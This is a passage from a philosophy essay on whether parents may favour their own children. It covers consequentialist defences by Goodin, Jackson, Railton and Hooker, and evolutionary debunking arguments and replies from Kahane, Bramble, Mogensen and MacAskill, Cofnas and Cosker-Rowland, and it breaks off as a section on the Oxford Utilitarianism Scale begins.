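A parent may have good reason to put their child first even without appealing to the feeling that the child comes first. Children might do better when their own parents look after them, and that would matter to someone who cared equally about every child. Many consequentialists defend favouritism in this way. They treat parents' love as a fact that any sensible plan for raising children has to use, not as evidence of what parents owe, so it doesn't trouble them if natural selection produced that love.

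### Sharing out the work

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, argues that special duties are "distributed general duties". His example is a beach where hundreds of people see a swimmer in trouble. If they all dive in, they will get in each other's way and several may drown, so it is better if the lifeguard goes. Everyone has a duty to rescue the drowning, and appointing a lifeguard gives that duty to one person. Hospital patients likewise do better with their own doctor than if every doctor divided the day equally among all the patients. Goodin's main concern is what people owe their compatriots, but the idea extends easily to families.

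An invented example shows how this could work for parents. Ten parents each have one child and 20 hours a week for childcare. Anyone who cares for a child must spend one hour a week just keeping up with what that child needs. Each further hour, whoever provides it, raises the child's chance of doing well by 5 percentage points.

- If the parents each look after their own child, every child gets 19 useful hours and has a 95% chance of doing well.
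- If the parents all divide their time equally among the ten children, every child gets two hours from each of them. Only one of the two is useful, so the child gets ten useful hours in total and has a 50% chance.

On average, 9.5 children do well under the first arrangement and 5 under the second. If parents in twenty families divided their time equally, each would have one hour per child, and keeping up would use all of it.

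This calculation gives every child the same weight, and biological parentage plays no part in it, so the parents would do just as well if they drew the children's names from a hat and took one each. Goodin accepts that the principle for assigning responsibilities is often largely arbitrary. But real parents usually know their own children already and badly want to look after them, and a draw would waste both advantages. Kin selection, which the debunker uses to discredit parents' convictions, helps to explain why the ordinary arrangement works.

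The arrangement works only if everybody has someone responsible for them. Goodin imagines a hospital patient whom no doctor is looking after because of a clerical error, and says that all the hospital's doctors become responsible for that patient. The stranger in the treatment case is in a similar position, since nobody else will pay. Goodin thinks this kind of responsibility falls on the whole group rather than any particular member, so the payer isn't clearly the one who must help. But he also thinks it is wrong for states to press their own citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people who have no protector. A payer who applied this to families could still choose the child, who has nobody else either, but would have to take the stranger's claim more seriously than a busy lifeguard takes the claims of swimmers on the next beach.

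### Knowing whom one is helping

Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) offers another reason to concentrate on a few people. He thinks that people should do what is likely to turn out well given what they know, and they can predict the effects of their actions much better for people they are familiar with. Suppose a gift would be worth 10 to your daughter if it suited her and 12 to a stranger if it suited him, but nothing to either if it didn't. You are 90% sure it would suit your daughter and 60% sure it would suit the stranger. The expected benefit is 9 for her and 7.2 for him, so an impartial person in your position would choose her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson thinks that the most efficient strategy for a dedicated consequentialist is to focus on a small group, which will involve forming close relationships.

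The argument is better at justifying how people spend their time than their money. Comforting a child takes personal knowledge, but a donor to a vaccination charity can rely on what the charity knows. The argument also doesn't help when someone already knows that the stranger would gain more. In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, the philosopher Michael Smith imagines Bloggs, who has $100 to give away. Bloggs believes that a stranger would get slightly more out of the money than his child would, and that the consequences are otherwise identical. He gives it to his child. Most people would do the same, but Jackson's point about knowledge can't justify it, because this example, like the treatment case, leaves no doubt about who would benefit more.

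### The wrong act from the right character

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare dealt with such cases by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person works out what would be best for everyone, counting all their interests equally. Only an "archangel", an imaginary being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, could do this perfectly. Ordinary people should mostly think at the intuitive level, where they follow firm dispositions that critical thinking has shown to be useful.

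Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, explains why a utilitarian would want people to have such dispositions. People often can't calculate the consequences of their actions, and when they try, they make mistakes and let their emotions interfere. They also need to rely on one another. Nobody would feel safe among people who broke promises whenever they thought it would do slightly more good. Children need to rely on their parents in much the same way. If a mother asked every month whether some other child had a better use for the piano money, her own child would probably not learn to play. On Hare's view, people should depart from these dispositions only in rare and extreme cases, and a stranger's needing treatment "somewhat more" is probably not one.

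Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, is blunter about what this implies. His example is a married couple, Juan and Linda, who live apart and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her. He could have sent the fare to Oxfam, which would have used it to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that this would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and Juan's guilt, and that Juan knows it. Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly. But if Juan were the kind of man who would have sent the money instead, he would be less devoted to Linda, and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and would do less good over his life. So Juan should have a character that sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing knowingly.

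Railton calls Juan's choice "wrong" only in the sense that Juan could have done something better, and whether anyone should blame him is a separate matter. Railton would presumably say the same about Bloggs and the payer. Most parents believe something stronger, that choosing their child is *right*, and Railton's view doesn't support that belief.

Smith suggests that the real worry about consequentialism is that if many people tried to follow it, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would end up worse off. Railton can answer that, if so, then by consequentialism's own standard, people should not try to follow it. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people adopt a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase their own theory from human memory, but this would not make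 the theory false. I think that is logically correct, though it leaves open the odd possibility that people ought never to believe the truth about what they ought to do.

### Public rules

Hooker's theory comes closer than Railton's to what parents believe, because it can make favouring their children a duty and not only a sign of good character. It says that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would produce the most expected welfare if nearly everyone accepted them, counting each person's welfare equally. If those rules tell parents to look after their own children first, a parent who pays to help their child instead of a stranger acts rightly, and one who pays to help the stranger instead may wrong the child.

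Hooker defends the theory against de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who judge each act by its own results but accept much of what he needs for his argument. They agree that societies should teach moral rules and that people should normally decide by them. They also doubt that blaming someone for following the best decision procedure could do any good. But they think it can be right to break a good rule in secret, and that if the secret gets out by bad luck, the public should at least sometimes react with hostility.

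Suppose a mother secretly spends the money on the stranger, who benefits more, and her neighbours find out. De Lazari-Radek and Singer may have to say both that she did the right thing and that her neighbours should condemn her for it. Hooker finds this very hard to believe. People ordinarily think blame should depend on what someone did, not on whether blaming them would be useful. If the best public rules determine when blame is appropriate, and blame is closely connected with wrongness, then the same rules should determine what is wrong.

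De Lazari-Radek and Singer can resist this by defining a wrong act as one that a person has decisive reason to avoid. Hooker replies that if you prefer toffee sorbet to strawberry and your choice affects nobody else, you have decisive reason to choose toffee, yet choosing strawberry isn't immoral. This is a good objection to the definition, but it also means that Hooker's rules don't settle what a parent has most *reason* to do. A parent could agree that abandoning the child would be morally wrong and still ask whether there was more reason to save the stranger.

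Hooker also disputes the debunking argument, partly with his example of the old, infertile relative, but his argument about rules would work even if the debunker had discredited every intuition about families. It does depend on an intuition about blame, which kin selection doesn't obviously explain.

Railton rejects theories like Hooker's because the best rules for a world where everyone follows them could have terrible results in a world where most people don't. "Every parent looks after their own child" is an excellent rule when all the parents follow it, but if half the parents have died, it leaves their children with nobody. Hooker has a reasonable answer, since the common-sense morality he describes includes a general duty to help others and especially to prevent disasters. The best rules would presumably include this duty too, and would require the surviving parents to take in the orphans.

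### When one family has a hundred times more

The parents in the invented example all had the same amount of time. Suppose that they continue to look after their own children, but that five of the families are rich and five are poor. A rich family has £100,000 to spend on its child and a poor one has £1,000. If a family spends *m* pounds, the child's chance of doing well is now

*m* / (*m* + 1,000)

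so that extra money helps less and less. Each rich family can send money to one poor family, but half of it gets lost on the way. These figures are also invented.

| Gift from the rich family | Left for its own child | Poor child then has | Own child's chance | Poor child's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £100,000 | £1,000 | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| £10,000 | £90,000 | £6,000 | 98.9% | 85.7% |
| £57,500 | £42,500 | £29,750 | 97.7% | 96.7% |
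| £90,000 | £10,000 | £46,000 | 90.9% | 97.9% |

The sum of the two chances is highest when the gift is about £57,500. By the same impartial reasoning, parents should spend all their *time* on their own child, but rich parents may spend only about 1.4 times as much *money* on theirs as the poor child has, instead of a hundred times as much. Keeping all the money would be best only if less than about 40p of every £1,000 given reached the other family.

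Someone choosing public rules might ask for less, because parents may work less hard if they have to give away more than half their money. But a gift of £10,000 achieves more than three-quarters of the possible improvement, and the rich child loses a tenth of a percentage point. An impartial argument against asking for that much would be hard to find.

Goodin reaches a similar conclusion about states. He thinks resources should be moved to states that have far more people to look after than their own resources allow. Railton adds that institutions can often look after people better than individuals can. Without organised disaster relief, people all over a country may have to interrupt their lives to help after a flood, but if there is a good publicly funded service, amateurs would mostly get in its way. A rich parent who wants to keep more time and money for their own family therefore has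 a reason to support institutions that look after other people's families.

### Caring for the wrong reason

Railton describes another husband, John, who is devoted to his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help when they are in a specially good position to do so, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else, and that life would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love. His explanation is close to Jackson's argument, and Anne might well be hurt to overhear it, since she might have hoped that he looked after her partly for her own sake. Williams's complaint about "one thought too many" applies to John even though he isn't choosing between two drowning people.

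Juan answers the same kind of praise by saying that he loves Linda, and even likes her. He adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, but only after his friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping. Juan usually acts out of love, with no thought of morality, but Railton says he meets a "counterfactual condition" because he would try to live differently if he came to believe that his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton compares this to a tennis player who plays better after he stops thinking about winning and learns to enjoy the game. The player's enjoyment is real, even though he would have given up this approach if it had made him lose.

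Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that this puts the problem in the wrong place. In their view, the conditions that govern Juan's relationship with Linda, including when he would end it, matter as well as his day-to-day motives. Railton had partly anticipated this objection. He replies that critics would have to show that this particular condition would destroy the marriage, since people's commitments often depend on moral character. Many wives would leave a husband who turned out to be a torturer, and nobody concludes that they never loved him.

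But Linda could lose Juan without doing anything wrong, just because he could do more good elsewhere, and that seems a worse threat to a marriage. Railton himself says it probably matters what a commitment depends on. His reply is more convincing for Juan, whose marriage would survive nearly any realistic moral check, than for a young child, who should not have to depend on a parent's view of what is best for the world.

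Brink (2001), in *Impartiality and Associative Duties*, raises a difficulty that remains even if everyone has the right motives. If a consequentialist counts friendship as valuable in itself, as Railton does, that value still gives you no reason to put your own friend ahead of a stranger's friend whom you could help just as much or more. Hooker can say that the best public rules give friends and children priority, but he has to explain that priority by the good the rules do for people in general. Someone who thinks the relationship matters in itself will find that explanation too indirect.

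### Duties that depend on circumstances

On all these accounts, what parents owe their children depends on which arrangements have the best results. If Sidgwick's institutions run by physicians and philosophers raised happier children, an impartial morality might require parents to hand theirs over. On Sidgwick's desert island, the orphan has nobody else, so Goodin's reasoning suggests that the castaways should look after the orphan as well as their own children.

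Consequentialists can accept much of this. Ordinary parental duties also depend on circumstances. Parents who live near a good school, for example, don't have to teach their children chemistry. Railton thinks that the demands of morality *should* vary with how bad the world is, what institutions exist and how other people behave. A duty to keep raising one's own children even when this was clearly worse for them would be hard to defend on any view. Few institutions seem likely to match a parent who has known a child since birth, so the duty to raise one's own children is fairly secure in practice.

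Goodin discusses a more awkward case. Well-off parents in Sweden know that the welfare state will feed their children if they don't, so it seems they should send all their own food to people starving in Africa. Goodin answers that one of people's more important duties is to organise politically so that the whole community helps, rather than trying to do it all themselves. That is a sensible first step, but it doesn't cover what the parents should do if their campaign fails. A rule consequentialist has a better answer, because a welfare state could not cope if every well-off parent relied on it to feed their children. Even so, most parents would say they owe their children food whether or not the welfare state could cope.

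### How much difference it makes

People who think relationships matter in themselves would agree with most of what these consequentialists recommend. Both groups think parents should stay up with a sick child, learn what the child fears and go to the school play, without first checking whether another child needs them more.

They may also disagree less about money than one would expect. Suppose a rich parent in the invented example thinks that the tie to their child multiplies the reason to help by 1.5. The best gift then falls from about £57,500 to about £52,000. If the tie multiplies the reason by ten, the best gift is still about £28,000, because each pound does much more for the poor child. To justify keeping everything, the parent would have to give their own child almost absolute priority, and few defenders of special obligations go that far.

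The two sides disagree most when the benefits are nearly equal, as they are for Bloggs and the payer. A multiplier of 1.5 is then enough to change the answer. Someone who thinks relationships are basic will usually say the payer should choose the child. Hooker can agree if the best public rules require it. Railton would say the stranger should get the money, but that a good parent would probably not give it to them.

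Lazar, Hooker and Railton also disagree about how to judge a payer who chooses the stranger over the child. On Lazar's account, the payer has betrayed the child. On Hooker's, the payer has broken a rule that protects children in general and should have protected this one. On Railton's, the payer has done the best thing available, but may have had to be a colder parent to do it.

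## Whether the debunking argument also undermines impartiality

Goodin, Hooker and Railton all assume that it is good for a sick child to recover and bad for anyone to be in pain. De Lazari-Radek and Singer assume this too when they argue that evolution discredits partial beliefs but not universal benevolence. Yet evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as easily as it explains parents' feelings about their children. If such an explanation is enough to discredit a belief, critics of partiality may have to give up the belief that pain is bad, which their own position depends on.

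### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants for the sake of argument that evolution explains partial beliefs but not universal benevolence. He then points out, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit, that universal benevolence requires people to give everyone's good equal weight but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. If the payer is certain that both patients' good matters equally but has no idea whether illness, pain or death is bad for them, the payer has no reason to pay for either treatment.

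Most people would fill the gap by saying that pain is bad and pleasure is good. But Kahane quotes Sharon Street, who asked her readers to imagine a creature that relished the sensation of its bones breaking. It would leave very few descendants. Selection would therefore lead creatures to treat pain as bad whether or not it was, and the belief fails de Lazari-Radek and Singer's third condition, that no plausible off-track explanation is available. This leads to a dilemma:

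1. If an off-track explanation discredits a belief, people must stop relying on their conviction that pain is bad, as well as on their conviction that parents owe their children more.
2. If the conviction about pain can survive its explanation, the conviction about children can survive in the same way.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had answered part of this in advance. If every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, they wrote, then no theory has an advantage over the others, and nobody has shown that all of them are false. Kahane replies with the example of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they admire him only because of brainwashing. They should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great at all, rather than go back to their disagreement.

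Some beliefs about well-being would presumably survive the debunking argument, because they did not increase anyone's reproductive success. One of Kahane's examples is the view that the good life consists in celibate communion with God. Universal benevolence would then give some guidance, but the payer might have to fund a monastery rather than medicine. Utilitarians will say this is absurd because suffering is obviously bad. Kahane points out that they would then be relying on a strong intuition to reject an argument, which Singer has criticised other philosophers for doing.

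Partial principles, like impartial ones, leave open what well-being is, so philosophers may not be able to discredit partiality first and settle that question later. A belief that one's children come first would not help spread a parent's genes unless the parent also had some idea of what was good for children. Kahane infers that if selection produced the partial belief, it must also have produced beliefs about pain and death. A debunker could reply that selection produced only an urge to feed and protect children, but would then have to explain how the urge became a belief about duty.

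### Four ways to save the badness of pain

Kahane considers four ways to escape, and argues that each of them also helps the partialist.

One response is to deny that evolution explains the belief about pain. Levy and Levy raised several general doubts about such explanations in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, and Cofnas (2020) adds another in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*. Kin selection would dispose me to favour *my* relatives, and it isn't obvious how this would lead me to believe that *everyone* should favour theirs. But these doubts protect partial beliefs at least as well as they protect the belief about pain. The selective debunker needs evolution to explain partial beliefs but not the belief about pain, which Kahane finds highly implausible.

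The debunker could instead appeal to reason. Evolution may have pushed people to believe that pain is bad, but perhaps they can also see by careful thought that it is. Many parents would say that they too have thought carefully, and still find that they owe their children more. If the debunker replies that these parents are mistaking an evolved feeling for an insight, a sceptic can say the same about pain. The debunker might have an argument showing that only the belief about pain survives reflection, but Kahane observes that such an argument would make the appeal to evolution unnecessary. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, argues that moral reflection isn't independent of evolved influences. If so, the appeal to reason fails for pain, partiality and benevolence.

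A more ingenious response is the third-factor reply. Natural selection doesn't favour moral beliefs for their truth, but some further fact might connect the two. Because pain usually accompanies injury, for example, selection has led creatures to believe that pain is bad. If pain really is bad, their belief is true even though its truth played no part in producing it. This reply assumes what is in dispute. Its defenders answer that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what they see, and that a ban on such assumptions would lead to doubt about everything.

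Kahane doesn't decide whether it is legitimate to begin with a firm conviction. If it is, a parent can also begin with the conviction that parents owe their children more than they owe others. If that conviction is true, selection has led parents to a true belief.

The last escape is to give up moral realism. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, describes realism as the view that moral claims express beliefs, that some of these are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on minds or language. Street uses evolution to argue against it. In Kahane's summary, her argument runs:

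1. If realism is true, then our evolutionary history implies that we have no moral knowledge.
2. We do have some moral knowledge.
3. So realism is false.

Street thinks that value depends on creatures' attitudes. On that view, pain can be bad because creatures hate it, even though evolution produced the hatred. But parents' love for their children is also an attitude, so the debunking argument against partiality fails too. Kahane adds that strict impartiality is very hard to defend if morality is constructed from human attitudes, most of which are partial.

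De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject Street's first premise because they think people could know that universal benevolence is true even if realism is correct. Kahane answers that Street could replace the second premise with "we know that suffering is bad". People would then have to choose between realism, which would let them keep universal benevolence but not the knowledge that pain is bad, and anti-realism, which would let them keep the badness of pain but not universal benevolence. He thinks many people would find the second option far more attractive, and wonders whether de Lazari-Radek and Singer would too. Singer once told him that he would be inclined to accept some form of anti-realism if nobody could answer the evolutionary argument against realism.

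### Whether pain is a special case

This assumes that the beliefs about pain and partiality are equally vulnerable to debunking. Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, argues that they aren't, and that the belief about pain is among the hardest to debunk.

Bramble first argues that an animal that hates pain already has a strong motive to keep away from fire. Believing that pain is bad would hardly strengthen this motive, and might even distract the animal from its young. So if evolution explains the belief, it probably does so by explaining the hatred of pain. The usual explanation is that injury hurt, so animals that hated pain took more care to avoid injury and left more offspring.

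Bramble suggests that early creatures may instead have hated pain before injury hurt at all. Random mutations would then have made injury painful for some of them, and these creatures would have survived better because they already hated the feeling. On this account, selection explains why injury hurts but not why creatures hate pain. Bramble proposes that they hated it because it was bad for them, and that even simple creatures could be aware of this in some way. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could then hold that pain is bad and still debunk partiality.

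He also considers that pain and the hatred of it may have evolved together. One hated feeling that accompanies many different dangers is easier for evolution to produce than a separate aversion to each. Bramble admits that this history would debunk the belief. He objects that any feeling could then have served as the signal, whereas pain seems to *deserve* hatred. People want many things not to happen without finding them aversive in the way that pain is.

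This is a weak reason to reject the third history. A warning that animals could easily ignore would be little use to them, so selection would favour a feeling that seemed impossible not to hate. Bramble's own history requires creatures to have felt and hated pain before it benefited them, and he gives no biological evidence that they did. He has shown that the standard explanation is less inevitable than Kahane suggests, but not that his own is more likely.

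Someone with toothache may feel that none of this history matters, because they can tell that the pain is bad just by having it. This would separate pain from partiality, since parents have no comparable experience of an obligation. Kahane discusses the suggestion in a footnote. People may know by introspection that they are in pain and what it is like, but on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view the *badness* of pain is an objective and presumably necessary truth, and it is unclear how anyone could learn such a truth by introspection. Evolution would also dispose people to believe that pain is bad whenever they felt it, so they can't easily tell whether they are perceiving its badness or just forming the belief they evolved to form.

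The toothache example still has some force, because it is much harder to imagine being wrong about agony than about family duties. But this only shows that one conviction is stronger than the other, and debunkers have argued that parents should not treat the strength of a conviction as evidence.

### Acting while unsure that pain is bad

Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, reply to Kahane that a debunking argument should lower people's confidence in a belief but never reduce it to zero. They do not defend the belief about pain. People who are unsure which moral theory is true can still act sensibly by scoring each option according to every theory and weighting each score by their confidence in that theory.

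In their example, an evil mastermind will electrocute two people unless you electrocute one. On a rights-based theory, refusing scores 25 and electrocuting the one person scores 5, and utilitarianism reverses these scores. If pain doesn't matter, each option scores 15 on both theories. The first three rows of the table use these scores. The last two rows assume that electrocuting someone without consent violates their rights even if it does no harm, so refusing still scores higher on the rights-based theory, by 20 to 10, when pain doesn't matter.

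| Case | Confidence in rights-based theory | Confidence in utilitarianism | Confidence that pain is bad | Score for electrocuting one | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debunking | 70% | 30% | 99% | 11.04 | 18.96 |
| Rights-based theory debunked | 30% | 70% | 99% | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| Badness of pain debunked too | 30% | 70% | 30% | 16.20 | 13.80 |
| Harmless shocks violate rights | 30% | 70% | 30% | 15.15 | 14.85 |
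| The same, with more doubt about pain | 30% | 70% | 10% | 14.05 | 15.95 |

Debunking the rights-based theory changes what you should do. In the third row, doubt about whether pain is bad brings the scores closer together but doesn't change which is higher. If pain isn't bad, your choice doesn't matter, so only the possibility that it is bad can affect the decision.

The same reasoning applies to the treatment case. Use the earlier invented figures, in which the child's recovery has a weight of 10, the stranger's has 12, and parenthood multiplies the child's by 1.5. If partiality is correct, the child leads by 3. If impartiality is correct, the stranger leads by 2. Let *p* be the payer's confidence in partiality and *q* the payer's confidence that recovery is good for people at all. Assuming that the two moral views share a common scale, the child's expected lead is

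*q* × [3*p* − 2(1 − *p*)] = *q*(5*p* − 2)

This is positive whenever *p* is above 0.4, for any *q* above zero. If debunking lowers *p* from 0.7 to 0.3, the payer should switch to the stranger, and doubts about well-being won't change that.

Mogensen and MacAskill acknowledge the exception in the bottom row of the table. A similar exception could arise for parents. Lazar thinks someone who abandons a friend also betrays her. If a parent who chose the stranger would betray the child even when the treatment did neither patient any good, growing doubt about well-being would favour the child.

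Kahane also worried about bizarre theories of well-being that escape debunking. Mogensen and MacAskill answer that losing confidence that pain is bad gives us no reason to become more confident that it is good, since that view has no plausibility of its own. They argue that we should instead become more confident that pain is neutral.

Their reply works well against the claim that universal benevolence would be useless, but it does less to show how far confidence in partiality should fall. They suggest that even 30% confidence that pain is bad may be too low, partly because philosophers still dispute whether debunking arguments work. That dispute should also limit how far confidence in partiality falls. If the payer's confidence falls only from 0.7 to 0.5, the child still has a lead of 0.5*q* and should get the money. Someone who rejects debunking arguments altogether because they are so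 sure that pain is bad has no reason to lower *p*.

### Where universal benevolence came from

In his dilemma, Kahane grants that evolution can't explain universal benevolence. Many critics deny this, arguing that people evolved to care about relatives and neighbours and then extended this concern to everyone by reasoning. In an example of Kahane's that Cofnas retells, a man feels compelled to count every blade of grass in his backyard. If somebody persuades him that his backyard isn't special, consistency will require him to count all the grass on earth. His new project is more consistent than the old one, but he has no better reason to pursue it. Likewise, if evolved concern for relatives has no authority, extending it to strangers may not give it any.

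Mogensen and MacAskill reply that partial theories are closer to the evolved judgments, so debunking those judgments should lower confidence in partial theories more. This reply is reasonable if utilitarians have an independent argument for extending concern from relatives to strangers. If their only argument is that strangers are relevantly like relatives, they depend on the judgment about relatives as much as anyone does.

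Cofnas offers a fuller explanation, which combines four causes that have nothing to do with moral truth. He notes that Jeremy Bentham first explicitly formulated the principle in England in 1780. First, people evolved to feel empathy, which helped them care for relatives and partners. Second, they pursue their own interests, and growing trade gave Europeans an interest in peace with foreigners. Third, they become less hostile to outsiders when they feel safe, as people in a rich and powerful Britain increasingly did. Fourth, they try to make their moral judgments consistent, so philosophers who felt empathy for animals needed to explain why human suffering counted for more. Bentham observed that a full-grown horse is more rational than a month-old infant, and concluded that what matters is whether a creature can suffer.

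Cofnas calls this a "how-possibly" explanation because it combines known causes with guesses about the conditions in which they operated. He thinks it is enough to debunk a belief in objective moral facts, and compares it to explanations of near-death experiences. Scientists don't know exactly why some people have visions of an afterlife when they nearly die. But since known brain processes could produce these visions, the visions give little reason to believe in an afterlife.

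Cofnas's history is speculative, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it neatly. The Chinese philosopher Mozi recommended equal concern for all people during the Warring States period, when China was hardly secure. Cofnas attributes this to Mozi's belief that Heaven regards everyone as its subject, but an account that can add a new cause for each exception is hard to refute. De Lazari-Radek and Singer set a low standard, however. Their third condition excludes any intuition that can plausibly be explained by an evolutionary *or other* off-track process, and Cofnas complains that they looked only for evolutionary ones. If speculative histories are enough to cast doubt on a belief, Cofnas's casts doubt on universal benevolence; otherwise, the explanation of partial beliefs also needs better evidence.

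Their other evidence for universal benevolence was that several religious traditions had independently reached something like it in the Golden Rule. Cofnas finds little support for this in the texts they cite. The Jewish sage Hillel did tell a convert that the whole Torah was commentary on "What you hate, do not do to others". But rabbinic writers also described circumcision, the sabbath and living in Israel as equal to all the commandments. Confucius taught a version of the rule, but his follower Mencius called Mozi a beast for supposedly denying that people have special obligations to their fathers. None of these versions requires people to maximise the good of everyone, let alone of animals. Cofnas suggests that teachers in different places simply discovered that people behave better when they imagine themselves in someone else's position.

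### Whether kin altruism is self-evident

Perhaps the origins of our belief in universal benevolence don't matter. Sidgwick's followers call a claim self-evident if properly understanding it is enough to justify believing it. Belief in a self-evident claim can have a cause, like any other belief, and still be justified.

In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, Crisp (2016) accepts this defence but points out that others can use it too. If a belief can remain self-evident after we discover its origins, then kin altruism, the principle that people should give priority to their relatives, can also resist debunking. Crisp repeats the point in 2025, despite his newer doubts about self-interest. He claims only that evolution doesn't prevent parents from finding it self-evident that they owe their children more, not that he has proved they do.

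Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, reaches a similar conclusion about egoism. Andes notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer use Jonathan Haidt's research to discredit the incest taboo without asking what his general theory implies for benevolence. On that theory, people respond emotionally first and make up reasons afterwards. More importantly, Andes argues, debunking is irrelevant if people can grasp moral principles by reason, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe. Evolution then discredits either both egoism and utilitarianism or neither.

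An appeal to self-evidence isn't enough on its own, because a committed racist could make one too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also require careful thinkers to agree independently, and most people now reject the racist's claim. But this requirement doesn't favour universal benevolence over kin altruism. Sidgwick denied that parents' special duties were self-evident, but Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree with Sidgwick. Cofnas cites a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers described themselves as consequentialists of any kind.

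### What a selective argument would need

One approach is to try to separate the judgments that evolution undermines from those it doesn't. Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, describes this approach as powerful but poorly understood. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the most detailed account of how it could work. A "local" argument targets only some moral beliefs, whereas Street's challenge is "global".

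Cosker-Rowland begins with a principle that is too strong, namely that a belief loses its justification if one would have held it even if it were false. Jurors with fingerprints, DNA and eyewitnesses are justified in believing the defendant guilty, even though they would also convict an innocent person if a vast conspiracy had planted all the evidence. A belief loses its justification when there is *good reason to think* that something misleading actually happened. Suppose Blake watches a video, reads some data and decides that virtual reality therapy works. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues, and that everyone in that half misread the data. She should no longer trust her conclusion, even though she may have been in the other half.

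A local argument therefore needs two empirical premises. There must be good reason to think an off-track process caused the target judgments, and no good reason to think this about the judgments to be spared. The debunker doesn't have to prove that the spared judgments are reliable. This helps answer Regina Rini, who argued that debunkers would face an infinite regress because they would have to show that each judgment they relied on came from a reliable process, and then defend that claim too. It also weakens Cofnas's case against benevolence, since a merely possible history may not be a good reason. Cosker-Rowland suggests that a good reason should make the off-track explanation more likely than not.

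The higher standard protects some partial beliefs too. Evolution very probably explains parents' feelings, but nobody has shown that it explains every considered belief about parental duty. Cosker-Rowland says that debunkers should classify judgments by how people reached them, not by their content. Alice never took part in the experiment and has read all the research on virtual reality therapy, so she can go on believing in the therapy whatever happened to Blake. Likewise, a parent who believes in special duties because parents caused their children's needs may keep that belief, even if a parent who has only a strong feeling has to give it up.

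Debunkers also need a reason to call a process off-track that doesn't depend on rejecting the belief it produced. An opponent of vaccines may tell a doctor that she trusts them only because she went to medical school. This gives the doctor no reason for doubt unless she already shares the opponent's low opinion of vaccines. A debunker likewise can't dismiss kin selection as misleading by assuming that parents have no special duties. The debunker can argue that selection rewards reproduction, whatever people owe one another, but the same argument can be made against beliefs about pain without assuming they are false.

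Cosker-Rowland describes two positions from which someone could make a local debunking argument without undermining their own view. One is internalism, the view that people have reasons to do only what serves their desires or aims. Its defenders support it with abstract arguments about what reasons are, and it isn't obvious why evolution would have led us to accept those arguments. Internalists can therefore consistently debunk the belief that parents have further reasons to favour their children, regardless of what the parents want. But most parents of a sick child desperately want the child to recover, so under internalism they would still have a reason to favour the child, while a father who had stopped caring about his son would not.

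The other position assumes, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer do, that evolution wouldn't lead people to care about strangers for their own sake. If so, evolution can't explain the direct intuition that there is reason to relieve a stranger's agony, or not to attack a stranger. This would partly answer Kahane, because evolution might explain why I think *my* pain matters without explaining why I think a stranger's does. Cosker-Rowland doesn't know whether the assumption is true. Cofnas's account of empathy suggests that it may not be, since a response that evolved to help relatives can extend to anyone visibly suffering. Even if these intuitions survive, they don't amount to universal benevolence. Nearly all partialists already agree that people shouldn't attack strangers and should rescue them when it is easy.

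Cosker-Rowland suggests that internalists could still arrive at a kind of utilitarianism without relying on intuitions about pain. They could define what is good in terms of people's reasons, so that it is good for everyone to get what they want, and then add Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good matters equally. Kahane thinks that beliefs about the value of satisfying desires are nearly as easy to debunk as beliefs about pain. Cosker-Rowland replies that people want many things that don't help them pass on their genes, such as finishing a painting while their family goes hungry, so there was little evolutionary pressure to value the satisfaction of every desire.

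A successful local argument would probably apply to more than family duties. Groups whose members keep their agreements can divide up work and share food, so evolution would favour the belief that breaking a promise is wrong in itself, whether or not it is. Cosker-Rowland thinks this argument is as strong as the one against partiality. If the payer had promised the money to the stranger, a debunker who accepted both arguments could no longer trust the intuition that the promise itself is a reason to pay the stranger.

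## Whether partial convictions survive reflection

Cosker-Rowland advises debunkers to classify beliefs by how people reached them, so it matters whether partial convictions survive reflection. Singer and Greene treat many of them as quick reactions that careful thought should correct. Crisp and Jeske expect many people to think carefully and still believe that they owe more to those close to them. Psychologists have gathered considerable evidence relevant to this disagreement, but little of it involves people reflecting for more than a few minutes.

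### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Psychologists used to study utilitarian thinking mainly with dilemmas like the footbridge case. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) objected that these dilemmas cover only half of utilitarianism. People with psychopathic traits are unusually willing to push the man off the bridge, but we would not expect them to give their savings to strangers abroad.

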